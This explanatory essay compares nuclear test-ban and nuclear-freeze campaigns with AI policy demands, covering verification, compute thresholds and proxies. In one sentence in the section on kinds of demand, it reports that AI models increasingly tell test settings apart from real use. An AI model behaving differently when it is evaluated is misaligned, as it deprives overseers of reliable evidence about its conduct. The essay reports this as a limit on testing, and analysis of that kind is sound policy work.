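# Simple, Checkable Demands: The Nuclear Freeze and Test Bans Compared with Campaigns on AI

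## What makes a political demand checkable

The twentieth-century campaigns against nuclear weapons mostly asked for things an outsider could count or observe. One wanted an end to test explosions, and another, the nuclear freeze campaign, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demands of campaigners on artificial intelligence (AI) range from a halt to the training of large models, through audits and licences, to a ban on machines that outthink people.

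A demand is checkable when an outsider can establish from evidence, without taking the word of the party it binds, that this party has fulfilled it. One example is "stop testing nuclear weapons". A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and in the open air it scatters radioactive debris, so a government can often detect a test on another continent with its own instruments. The demand "develop AI safely" is not checkable because it concerns a quality of conduct rather than a specific act. Any AI company can reply, perhaps sincerely, that it already develops AI safely, and nobody outside the company can name an observation that would prove it wrong.

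Arms-control specialists call that work verification. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and the London research centre VERTIC, defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) defined it almost identically and warned that some violations may go undetected or unconfirmed, including work on items with both civilian and military uses. The warning is relevant to AI because the same chips, and often the same models, have both uses.

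Verification deters cheating to some degree even though it punishes no one and need not catch every breach, because, as UNIDIR and VERTIC point out, a state considering cheating can never be certain that it will get away with it. Verification also lets an honest party prove its honesty. A company that really does develop AI safely cannot prove it if the only demand is that it do so "safely".

### Four kinds of demand

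An input-defined demand limits what goes into making a thing. An example would be a cap on the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, since every nuclear weapon needs at least one of them. For AI, the usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each operation counts as one FLOP, or floating-point operation.

An activity-defined demand is a demand to stop a particular action. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), which has five short articles, commits each party not to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. This is a bright line, a rule that a party has either broken or not. The AI counterpart would be a moratorium, or temporary stop, on training the most capable models.

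Outcome-defined demands forbid a result or a capability, regardless of how it is achieved. In the preamble of the 1963 treaty, the three original parties proclaim one such demand, general and complete disarmament, as their principal aim. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, is another.

Finally, a process demand requires someone to follow a procedure. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether the declarations are correct and complete, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). In AI, the most common procedure so far is publishing a safety plan. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

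Actual rules mix these kinds and are easy to misread. The 2023 American executive order on AI required developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. The threshold determined only who had to follow this procedure, although it could be mistaken for a cap on an input.

The kind of demand also limits what a checker can find out. Checking a process demand can show that a company wrote a plan or underwent an audit, but not whether its model is safer as a result. An outcome-defined demand addresses the danger directly but requires a test for the outcome. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies this as the difference from nuclear arms control. Satellites and electronic surveillance provide physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, but no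 comparable method detects what harm an AI system will do before it does it. Testing a model's abilities is of limited help because models have begun to distinguish test settings from real use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as increasingly common.

### Three ways of being simple

People who praise a demand as "simple" may mean that it is easy to state, easy to write into law, or easy to verify, and a demand can have one of these qualities without the others.

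In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver compares three possible rules for a regulator who wants airline pilots to retire once the risk of letting them fly outweighs the cost of replacing them. The first grounds every pilot at sixty. The second grounds any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses long tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. Diver judges each rule by whether its words have a settled meaning (transparency), whether people can apply it without great effort (accessibility), and whether it produces the results the regulator wanted (congruence). The age limit is perfectly transparent but grounds many pilots who should keep flying. The "unreasonable risk" rule is short and fits the regulator's purpose, but examiners will disagree about what it means. The tables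 may sort pilots accurately but are very hard to use.

Adding exceptions doesn't help much either. If the regulator exempts fit sixty-year-olds, someone has to define "fit". Defining it as "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again, while requiring people to lift a certain weight and run five miles in forty minutes is precise but tests the wrong thing. The demand to "develop AI safely" is vague in the same way as the "unreasonable risk" rule.

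A demand can become law without being easy to check. "No germ weapons" is as easy to say as "no nuclear tests", and the Biological Weapons Convention made it law. But the convention has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that states have notoriously violated it.

The difficulty with banning nuclear tests starts with drafting the treaty. Governments adopted a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, which would also forbid underground explosions. Small Wars Journal (2026) objects that the treaty bans explosions without clearly defining one, and notes that before 1995 the United States classed low-yield explosions as experiments. But Liang (2026), in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the negotiating parties all understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction.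 Such an understanding is still weaker than a clause in the treaty. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* describes how a dispute over definitions can become a dispute over intent when a state can choose between the words "test" and "experiment".

Very small explosions are also hard to verify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The treaty organization's monitoring network had detected two tiny seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. But the network is built to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The treaty provides further tools for small explosions, but nobody can use them until it enters into force. So "no tests" is checkable only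 down to a certain size, and below that the public has to judge between governments' competing claims.

By contrast, a legislator can write a limit on training compute as a number, and an engineer can easily calculate how much compute a training run uses, but hardly anyone in a crowd would know what 10²⁶ operations are.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers build one using specialised chips that they own or rent in data centers. Workers first collect and clean text, images and other data. In the large training run, or pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples while software adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

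The training run produces a base model, which developers refine in post-training. They might train it on worked examples in a specialised field, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. Engineers then add filters, web access and other tools, and the company releases the result to its own staff, to customers, or to everyone as a file of weights, which nobody can recall once it is released.

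Demands can attach at each of these points. Chips and buildings are physical objects, so inspectors can check an input-defined demand that limits them. A demand can also call for stopping the training run or capping its size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100, a chip now some years old, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. To reach 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 of those chips for more than ten weeks. A run of that size is hard to carry out by accident or to hide from whoever supplies the machines.

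Later stages of AI development are harder to check. Developers repeat post-training many times on the same base model, and other firms do it too. Public release is easy to see, and a licensing rule could apply then, but the company may already have used the model internally for some time. Outsiders know especially little about that internal use.

### Precise measures that miss the danger

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger one cares about. A rule that retires pilots at sixty uses age as a proxy for failing eyesight and slowing reactions. Such a rule forces out a healthy pilot of sixty-one and lets an ailing one of fifty-eight keep flying. Its precision guarantees that people will agree on whether it applies, but not that it identifies the dangerous pilots.

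A proxy can track one danger well and another poorly. The preamble to the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* lists ending the radioactive contamination of the environment and ending the arms race among its aims. Explosions in the open air are an excellent proxy for contamination but a poor one for the arms race, because the treaty lets a state test underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses its borders. A supporter who feared fallout and one who feared better warheads could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same treaty.

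Training compute is only an indirect measure of the harm people fear. More compute tends to mean a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more damage, but neither relationship is close. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler also call it an imperfect proxy, but they defend a narrower use, as a first filter to pick out the models worth examining. Regulators can estimate compute before a model exists, which they cannot do with its abilities or its number of users. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), training compute can be measured reliably but may track risk badly, while data on how people use a released model can track risk well but may be hard to get. Researchers have not agreed on how to weigh ease of measurement against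 relevance to risk.

The links have weakened since 2024. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the operations. They acknowledged that the effect could be disproportionately large, citing estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains were coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used. Developers can also cheaply transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one by training it on the large model's outputs, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples, though this requires a strong model to copy from. Even an accurate count of pre-training operations would miss all of these gains.

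### Five questions for any demand

The difficulties so far suggest five things to ask of a demand, whether it concerns warheads or software.

1. What does it count? Explosions, missiles, operations and published documents are all possible answers. If the only answer is an adjective such as "responsible", the remaining questions have nothing to work on.

2. Who can check it without the help of the party it binds? States watch one another's arsenals with satellites, seismometers and radars, their "national technical means". For AI, Heim and Koessler suggest that the companies that rent out computing power could confirm how much a developer used. That works less well when the developer trains on its own machines, as some do. Where remote instruments fall short, access can make up for them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue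 that inspectors inside data centers could often stand in for monitoring technology that does not yet exist. Inspectors need an invitation, however, and in arms control a state usually gets only as much access to others as it grants them.

3. Where does the line lie? Zero is the easiest place to defend. Any other number invites the question why it should not be a little higher, and with compute there are errors on both sides, since a low threshold sweeps in harmless models and a high one lets dangerous ones through.

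4. How does the line age as technology changes? An explosion in the atmosphere is the same event now as in 1963. Training compute, by Heim and Koessler's figures, had been growing about fourfold a year, a pace at which the largest models would reach a line ten times above them in some twenty months. Better algorithms meanwhile get the same ability out of fewer operations, so a fixed line can come to cover too many models and too few dangers at once. Somebody has to keep moving it, and supporters have to trust whoever that is.

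5. Can a supporter tell that the other side has met it? This matters for holding a movement together, a subject with its own research literature, and even a test ban does not give a clean answer. The comprehensive treaty needs ratification by 44 particular countries, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are still missing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports. By that measure the campaign has been failing for thirty years. Yet of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than a dozen fall within the past three decades, and a supporter who counts explosions could fairly have thought the matter all but won, at least until February 2026, when a senior American official, whom Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, quotes, said that the United States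 would return to testing.

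## The campaign to ban nuclear tests

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected the force of eight million tons of TNT and got about fifteen million. Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, spread far beyond the area they had predicted and reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died and others fell seriously ill.

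A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, asked in parliament for a "Standstill Agreement" on the explosions themselves, even if an end to producing and stockpiling the bombs had to wait (House of the People, *Parliamentary Debates*, 1954). India had already been pressing at the United Nations for a ban on the weapons. The new request was much smaller and concerned the one part of the arms race that people in other countries could observe.

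Concern about fallout built public support for a test ban. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if open-air testing continued, while Edward Teller, a leading weapons designer, replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more. In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and later Women Strike for Peace organised protests. In St. Louis, the Baby Tooth Survey collected children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout that the body stores in bones and teeth as if it were calcium.

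But the weapons laboratories could answer a campaign about fallout by testing underground instead of ending tests. The United States showed this was possible in September 1957, when it exploded a small bomb called Rainier deep enough under Nevada to contain all its radioactive products. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, quote the man in charge of the Livermore laboratory's tests, who had sometimes waited three weeks for a safe wind and wanted a method that did not depend on the weather.

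### How outsiders detect a test

In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that a simple pledge not to test would be enough, because other countries would detect any nuclear explosion and a government that broke its pledge would be exposed. Eisenhower replied that instruments would probably detect the largest explosions, but that nobody could be sure of detecting smaller ones in a country as vast as the Soviet Union. The history of the talks in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* calls verification the central and most persistent barrier to a treaty.

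Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how well instruments could detect nuclear tests. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account from the CIA's archives, describes the methods they agreed on.

An explosion in the open air leaves the most evidence. Wind carries the debris for thousands of kilometres. Ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart can detect debris from a one-kiloton bomb (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) five to twenty days later, but by then it is hard to tell exactly where it came from. A sample collected by aircraft within two to five days can give a much more precise time and place. The blast also produces a pressure wave in the air and a pulse of radio energy, although a meteor can produce a similar wave and lightning a similar pulse.

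Sound travels so well in the oceans that underwater instruments can pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. The experts also discussed satellites that would detect gamma rays and neutrons from tests in space, but they recommended no method for such tests because neither side showed any experience of detecting explosions at that height.

That left tests deep underground, where the rock traps the debris and only seismic waves get out.

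### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The experts accepted one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault and pushes in some directions while pulling in others, so the ground drops first at some stations. Analysts needed a clear first movement at five or more stations to use this test.

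The first movement from a small bomb is tiny, and the ordinary trembling of the ground can hide it. Small earthquakes are also very common. Richards and Zavales say that about ten a day produce waves comparable in size to those from Rainier, a bomb of only 1.7 kilotons.

More stations would help, but the two sides disagreed about how many. An American proposal called for some 650 stations, enough to identify 90 percent of events down to one kiloton, while the Soviet delegation wanted about 100. They settled on 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events only from five kilotons upward. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events the stations could not identify, perhaps 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American. They might have to drill many hundreds of feet to find proof.

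Within months American officials lost confidence in these figures. In January 1959 they reported that new tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected, so the agreed network would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero.

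Some of the doubts were better founded. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large enough cavern could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic, but people have used the idea to argue against test bans ever since. When the United States exploded a three-kiloton device about 350 metres underground in New Mexico in December 1961, the seismic data indicated a depth of about 130 kilometres, so anyone relying on those data would have called it an earthquake.

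### The moratorium

While the diplomats negotiated, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing. The last Soviet test of 1958 took place on 3 November, and the pause lasted almost three years without a treaty. Each government had publicly stated its own conditions. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before testing again. France, which had not joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

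On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks. That October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, which American officials estimated at 58 megatons.

Some American officials had suspected secret Soviet tests during the pause, but according to the U.S. Department of State history, the negotiating powers refrained. The moratorium did not cover preparation. The Soviet Union had plainly been preparing its new series for some time, whereas the American government had not even let its laboratories buy cable, in case that looked like a plan to resume testing. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. The Soviet Union therefore came out ahead of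 the United States, which had interpreted the moratorium more strictly.

### Seven inspections or three

The dispute over underground tests was increasingly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. In 1961 the United States asked for twenty visits and the Soviet Union offered three.

The Americans and the British based their figure for inspections on the number of seismic events that instruments could not identify. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspection as a cover for spying and treated the figure as a political concession. As seismologists discovered that they had overestimated the number of Soviet earthquakes, the American figure fell to between eight and ten and then to seven. The Soviet figure went from three to none and back to two or three.

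A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two informal conversations in late 1962 between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. Dean said afterwards that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections. The Soviets had apparently understood two to four, and in December Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept the "offer".

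In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between seven and three inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), also shows why a compromise on the number would not have been enough. The two sides disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the team and which events would qualify, as well as the order in which to settle these matters.

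By this point the campaign's simple demand had led to an argument that few of its supporters could judge. "No tests" was easy to understand, but whether seven visits a year were enough to enforce it depended on earthquake statistics, which the experts kept revising.

### The 1963 treaty

The governments broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The United States and Britain had offered such a treaty in August 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it allowed underground testing. In May 1963, according to the IAEA, 34 American senators proposed a resolution supporting a partial ban. Khrushchev accepted the idea on 2 July. When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and the negotiators finished the text in ten days. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

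The treaty has no inspectors or control posts. Each state watches the others with its own instruments, which both sides considered good enough to detect tests in the air, the sea and space. The ban extends to "any other nuclear explosion" because, without further controls, nobody could tell a peaceful blast from a weapon test. The treaty also forbids underground tests that send debris across a border, which stops a government from covering a bomb on the surface with some earth and calling the test underground.

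Accounts differ on how much the campaign contributed to limits on nuclear testing. David Cortright, a scholar and longtime disarmament advocate writing for the Kroc Institute, credits protest with most progress in nuclear arms control, including the limits on atmospheric tests. Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, considers such claims significantly overstated and argues that American leaders did better at arms control when they resisted the movement's demands. Documents from 1962 suggest that public worry about fallout reached Kennedy. He wanted new atmospheric tests to follow soon after their announcement, and he asked whether a photographer might get a picture of the mushroom cloud. According to a memorandum of the meeting, everyone except him seemed to think radiation in milk "was no real problem". But he had other reasons to want a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis that October,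 and American strategy was moving away from the very large warheads that most needed testing in the air.

### Testing after the treaty

If the aim was to stop nuclear tests, the treaty failed. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, lists 178 tests for 1962, a record for a single year. But Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week. There have been more than 2,000 tests since 1945, so roughly 500 took place in the eighteen years before the treaty. The average number of tests per year nearly doubled afterwards.

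The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate that the military's support for the treaty depended on an extensive programme of underground tests. American officials began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, the month the three governments signed the treaty.

Critics of the treaty charge that by removing the fallout, it also removed the public pressure for a complete ban. Later events fit this charge. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. The main technical objection no longer held, yet governments did not agree on a comprehensive treaty until 1996. With fallout out of the news, they could leave the issue alone at little political risk.

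Campaigners may not have given up anything they could have had. In 1963 Khrushchev was refusing all inspections, and a complete ban without them had little chance in the Senate. Holding out for one might only have led to more fallout. The partial treaty made the air cleaner. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says it also helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive, though it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race.

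The nuclear freeze campaign took up the demand again in the 1980s. The group American Peace Test began a campaign that, according to Cortright, persuaded Congress to cut off money for tests in 1992. The Soviet Union had already stopped testing in 1990.

### From 150 kilotons to zero

*Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Nikitin, 2016) lists three treaties that entered into force between 1963 and 1990 and limited nuclear tests without banning them all. One was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. A cap is harder to check than a ban because seismologists must estimate the explosion's size as well as show that it was nuclear, and that estimate depends on the surrounding rock.

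Richards and Zavales give the formulas that seismologists eventually worked out for two test sites, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

By the second formula, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would register at about magnitude 6.1. Someone who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would get about 470 kilotons and accuse the Soviet Union of testing at three times the limit. Limits on AI training compute also rely on a conversion, from the number of operations used to how dangerous the model is, and that conversion changes over time.

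The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 replaced the cap with a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", in the wording published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation. It also replaced the old yearly quota of inspections with a procedure for requesting them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017), any party can request an inspection, 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve it, and the suspected party cannot refuse access. The United States was the first to sign, but the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 after three days of debate.

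Monitoring has still improved greatly. According to Corden (2013), a National Research Council committee found in 2012 that a cheater, even one testing in a cavern, would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection by open networks to 10 percent. Only North Korea has openly tested nuclear weapons this century, most recently on 3 September 2017, according to the CTBTO's *Frequently asked questions*.

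The argument has therefore moved to much smaller explosions. In "hydronuclear" weapons experiments, the nuclear reaction releases less energy than the conventional explosive that sets it off. Corden notes that other definitions of the term put the limit at the equivalent of about four pounds of explosive, or include experiments that never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. American officials use the term "zero-yield" standard for the rule against any experiment that does reach one. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, reports that Russia's internal definition of a test apparently begins at one metric ton of TNT. If so, Russia could truthfully deny a smaller test that Washington accuses it of conducting.

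Schneider, who wants the United States to resume testing, collects the American accusations against Russia and China. Since 2019 officials have said that Russia probably does not keep to zero yield. In November 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate's intelligence committee, said the CIA assesses that both Russia and China have carried out tests above the zero-yield standard. The evidence is largely secret, and the public record is less certain. In a 2020 report that Schneider quotes, the State Department asserted that Russian experiments had created nuclear yield, but admitted it did not know how many self-sustaining ones, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019.

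Specialists also disagree about how much such experiments matter. The 2012 committee thought they could bring Russia "some benefit" but were unlikely to give it new strategic weapons outside its past testing experience. Schneider cites a former director of the Livermore laboratory who believed that tests of under one ton could give high confidence in how a weapon performs at low yield. Tests this small may have violated even the 1963 treaty. Schneider repeats a Soviet designer's reported remark that his colleagues blew up small devices in shallow trenches and then bulldozed the site, which would have breached the treaty if they did it after 1963.

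In October 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, spoke of "resuming testing", which Schneider takes to mean nuclear explosions. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, said he thought the order meant "system tests" without a nuclear explosion.

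## The nuclear freeze campaign

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the proposal behind the nuclear freeze campaign, entered arms control as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. There she learned of the 1963 deadlock over whether to allow seven inspections or three. According to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, she wondered, "Why not compromise on five?" The two governments disagreed about more than the number, but it was a natural question for an outsider, and Forsberg later wrote her proposal for outsiders.

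In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told a meeting of activists that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". That December she began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". In the Call, published in 1980, she proposed "a mutual freeze", under which both countries would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as missiles and new planes whose main purpose was to carry them. She described this as a verifiable first step towards reductions. By her count the two countries had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build 20,000 more.

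Governments had considered freezes before. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* recounts that the United States proposed a partial one in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused because it would have locked in Soviet inferiority. In 1970 the Senate asked for a suspension of further work on strategic (long-range) weapons. Forsberg's version covered far more, yet was short enough to fit on a ballot. Its demand was defined by activity, with the limit set at zero new weapons.

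### Town meetings, ballots and Congress

In November 1980 voters in three state senate districts of western Massachusetts approved a freeze measure by about three to two. In the same election Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a promise to rebuild American military strength. When peace groups met in Washington the following March, some wanted a broader campaign against militarism, but the conference chose to focus on the freeze. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class".

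In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 towns passed freeze resolutions at their annual meetings. Cornwall considered the freeze between agenda items on a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a parking lot. In Northfield the freeze lost by one vote. *Calling to Halt* quotes several opponents who thought a town meeting should not advise the president on foreign policy, but none who said they couldn't understand the proposal.

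On 12 June a crowd marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. *Calling to Halt* puts its size at about 750,000, and *The Nation* puts it at a million.

In California the organisers adapted the text to win over moderate voters. State law did not allow a ballot question on national policy, so their Proposition 12 required the governor to write to the president. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who joined the campaign, had the drafters add an assurance that the United States would verify Soviet compliance. He also had them remove a clause about spending the savings on social needs, because polls suggested that it could lose the measure nearly 10 percent of the vote. Michigan and New Jersey kept such clauses, according to the ballot texts in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a critique by the conservative Heritage Foundation. People who voted for the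 freeze in different states therefore voted for slightly different proposals.

About 30 percent of American voters had a freeze question on their ballots in 1982, in ten states and 37 cities and counties, according to *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. The freeze won in nine of the ten states. Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute, says more than 18 million people voted, 60 percent of them in favour. None of these votes bound the federal government.

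Congress took up the freeze on 10 March 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield and two members of the House introduced identical resolutions. Their wording was softer than Forsberg's because it asked the superpowers to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, which a government could claim to be doing as soon as it opened talks. Reagan backed a rival text by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner, under which the superpowers would first reduce their forces to equal levels and then freeze them. On 5 August the House chose, by 204 votes to 202, a resolution that also put reductions before a freeze.

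Freeze supporters claimed to have gained 20 to 30 House seats in the November 1982 elections. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but opponents had added many amendments. One would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time, and another required negotiators to protect a "vigorous program" of weapons research and development. The National Academies describes the result as "a complex set of sometimes contradictory provisions". Both sides claimed victory. On 31 October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a freeze amendment.

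At a conference in December 1983, the campaign's representatives decided to ask Congress for a legally binding cut-off of money for testing warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. This lost them votes because some members of Congress had supported both the freeze resolution and the MX, a new land-based missile with multiple warheads, and could not support the new proposal and still vote for the missile. The looser text had attracted a larger majority partly because it committed its supporters to so little.

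### What counted as production

In September 1982 a group of weapons and arms-control specialists questioned Forsberg in a Senate office building. The transcript is in the Federation of American Scientists' *To What Extent Can the Arms Race Be Frozen?* (1982). Carl Duckett, a former head of science and technology at the CIA, began by asking whether "production" meant the final assembly of a weapon or the manufacture of its hundreds of components.

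Forsberg said she had three steps in mind: making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, shaping them into the nuclear parts of a warhead, and assembling those parts with the rest. Fuel for naval reactors would be exempt. Duckett replied that, as far as he knew, the United States did not have a clear idea of how much material already existed. Without a reliable starting inventory, an inspector who later found a stock of plutonium could not easily tell whether it was newly made.

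Duckett also doubted that anyone could freeze the quality of missile guidance without restricting space flight, because a country could test a new guidance system on its civilian rockets for years and then fit it to its missiles within months. Forsberg suggested that observers might attend missile maintenance, and argued that a few secret upgrades were no reason to let both sides go on building whole new systems. She thought the freeze only had to last five to ten years, while the governments negotiated reductions.

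Even an unchanged arsenal requires some production. Thermonuclear weapons contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, half of which decays in about twelve years. Under a freeze, each side would still have had to run reactors to replace it. Parts also wear out, so a treaty would have had to define when a repair became an improvement. Forsberg addressed some of these issues in *Scientific American* in November 1982, but the National Academies found that the proposal never had an authoritative detailed text.

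### The model freeze of 1982

Christopher Paine and Thomas Karas, who worked for the Federation of American Scientists, a group that supported arms control, made the most systematic attempt to find out whether a freeze could be checked. In the federation's *Verification of a Freeze* (1982), they divided a model freeze into separate bans and asked how well American intelligence could monitor each one.

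| What the freeze would cover | How the United States would monitor it | The federation's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| New long-range and intermediate-range missiles in the field | Satellites count silos and look for the bases that mobile launchers need | Silos are easiest; mobile launchers are harder but manageable |
| Flight tests of new missiles | Satellites, radars and listening posts follow the 20 to 30 firings that a new design needs | High confidence |
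| Nuclear explosions | Seismometers on Soviet soil, satellites, and inspections of suspicious events | Adequate, apart from occasional very small tests |
| Missile assembly | Satellites watch the closed plants | The United States could verify a shutdown |
| Warhead production | Satellites watch the closed plants, and international safeguards follow | Verifiable for two or three years at first |
| Numbers of nuclear-armed aircraft, ships and artillery | Nuclear units have distinctive training, communications and security | Moderate to high confidence |
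| Minor changes to existing missiles | The ban on test flights would limit what such changes could achieve | Hard to detect directly |

The confidence about factories was based on more than twenty years of watching them. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 1981 that it had identified 134 major assembly plants for Soviet weapons of all kinds, and over 3,500 installations that supplied them. A closed plant should have nothing going in or out, so analysts would only have to notice that it had restarted, not estimate how much it was making.

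Paine and Karas thought satellites alone could verify the ban on warhead production for two or three years, because they estimated that secretly duplicating the closed factories would take at least that long. In the meantime, the two governments could agree to place their nuclear facilities and stocks under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards.

The federation did not think that every ban needed a high chance of detection, and it cited Harold Brown, secretary of defense under President Carter. American officials described their monitoring as "low confidence" if it had less than a 50 percent chance of catching a violation. But Brown argued that a Soviet official considering cheating would probably regard even a slightly less than 50 percent chance of discovery as "a prohibitively high risk". The official would not know exactly what American instruments could detect, and would also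 have to worry about defectors and accidents for as long as the project lasted.

The risk of discovery accumulates over time. If a monitoring system has only a 20 percent chance of discovering a secret programme each year, and the years are independent, its chance of discovering the programme within five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The federation concluded that moderate or even low confidence in verification was enough for the lesser provisions, provided that the United States could verify the most important ones with high confidence.

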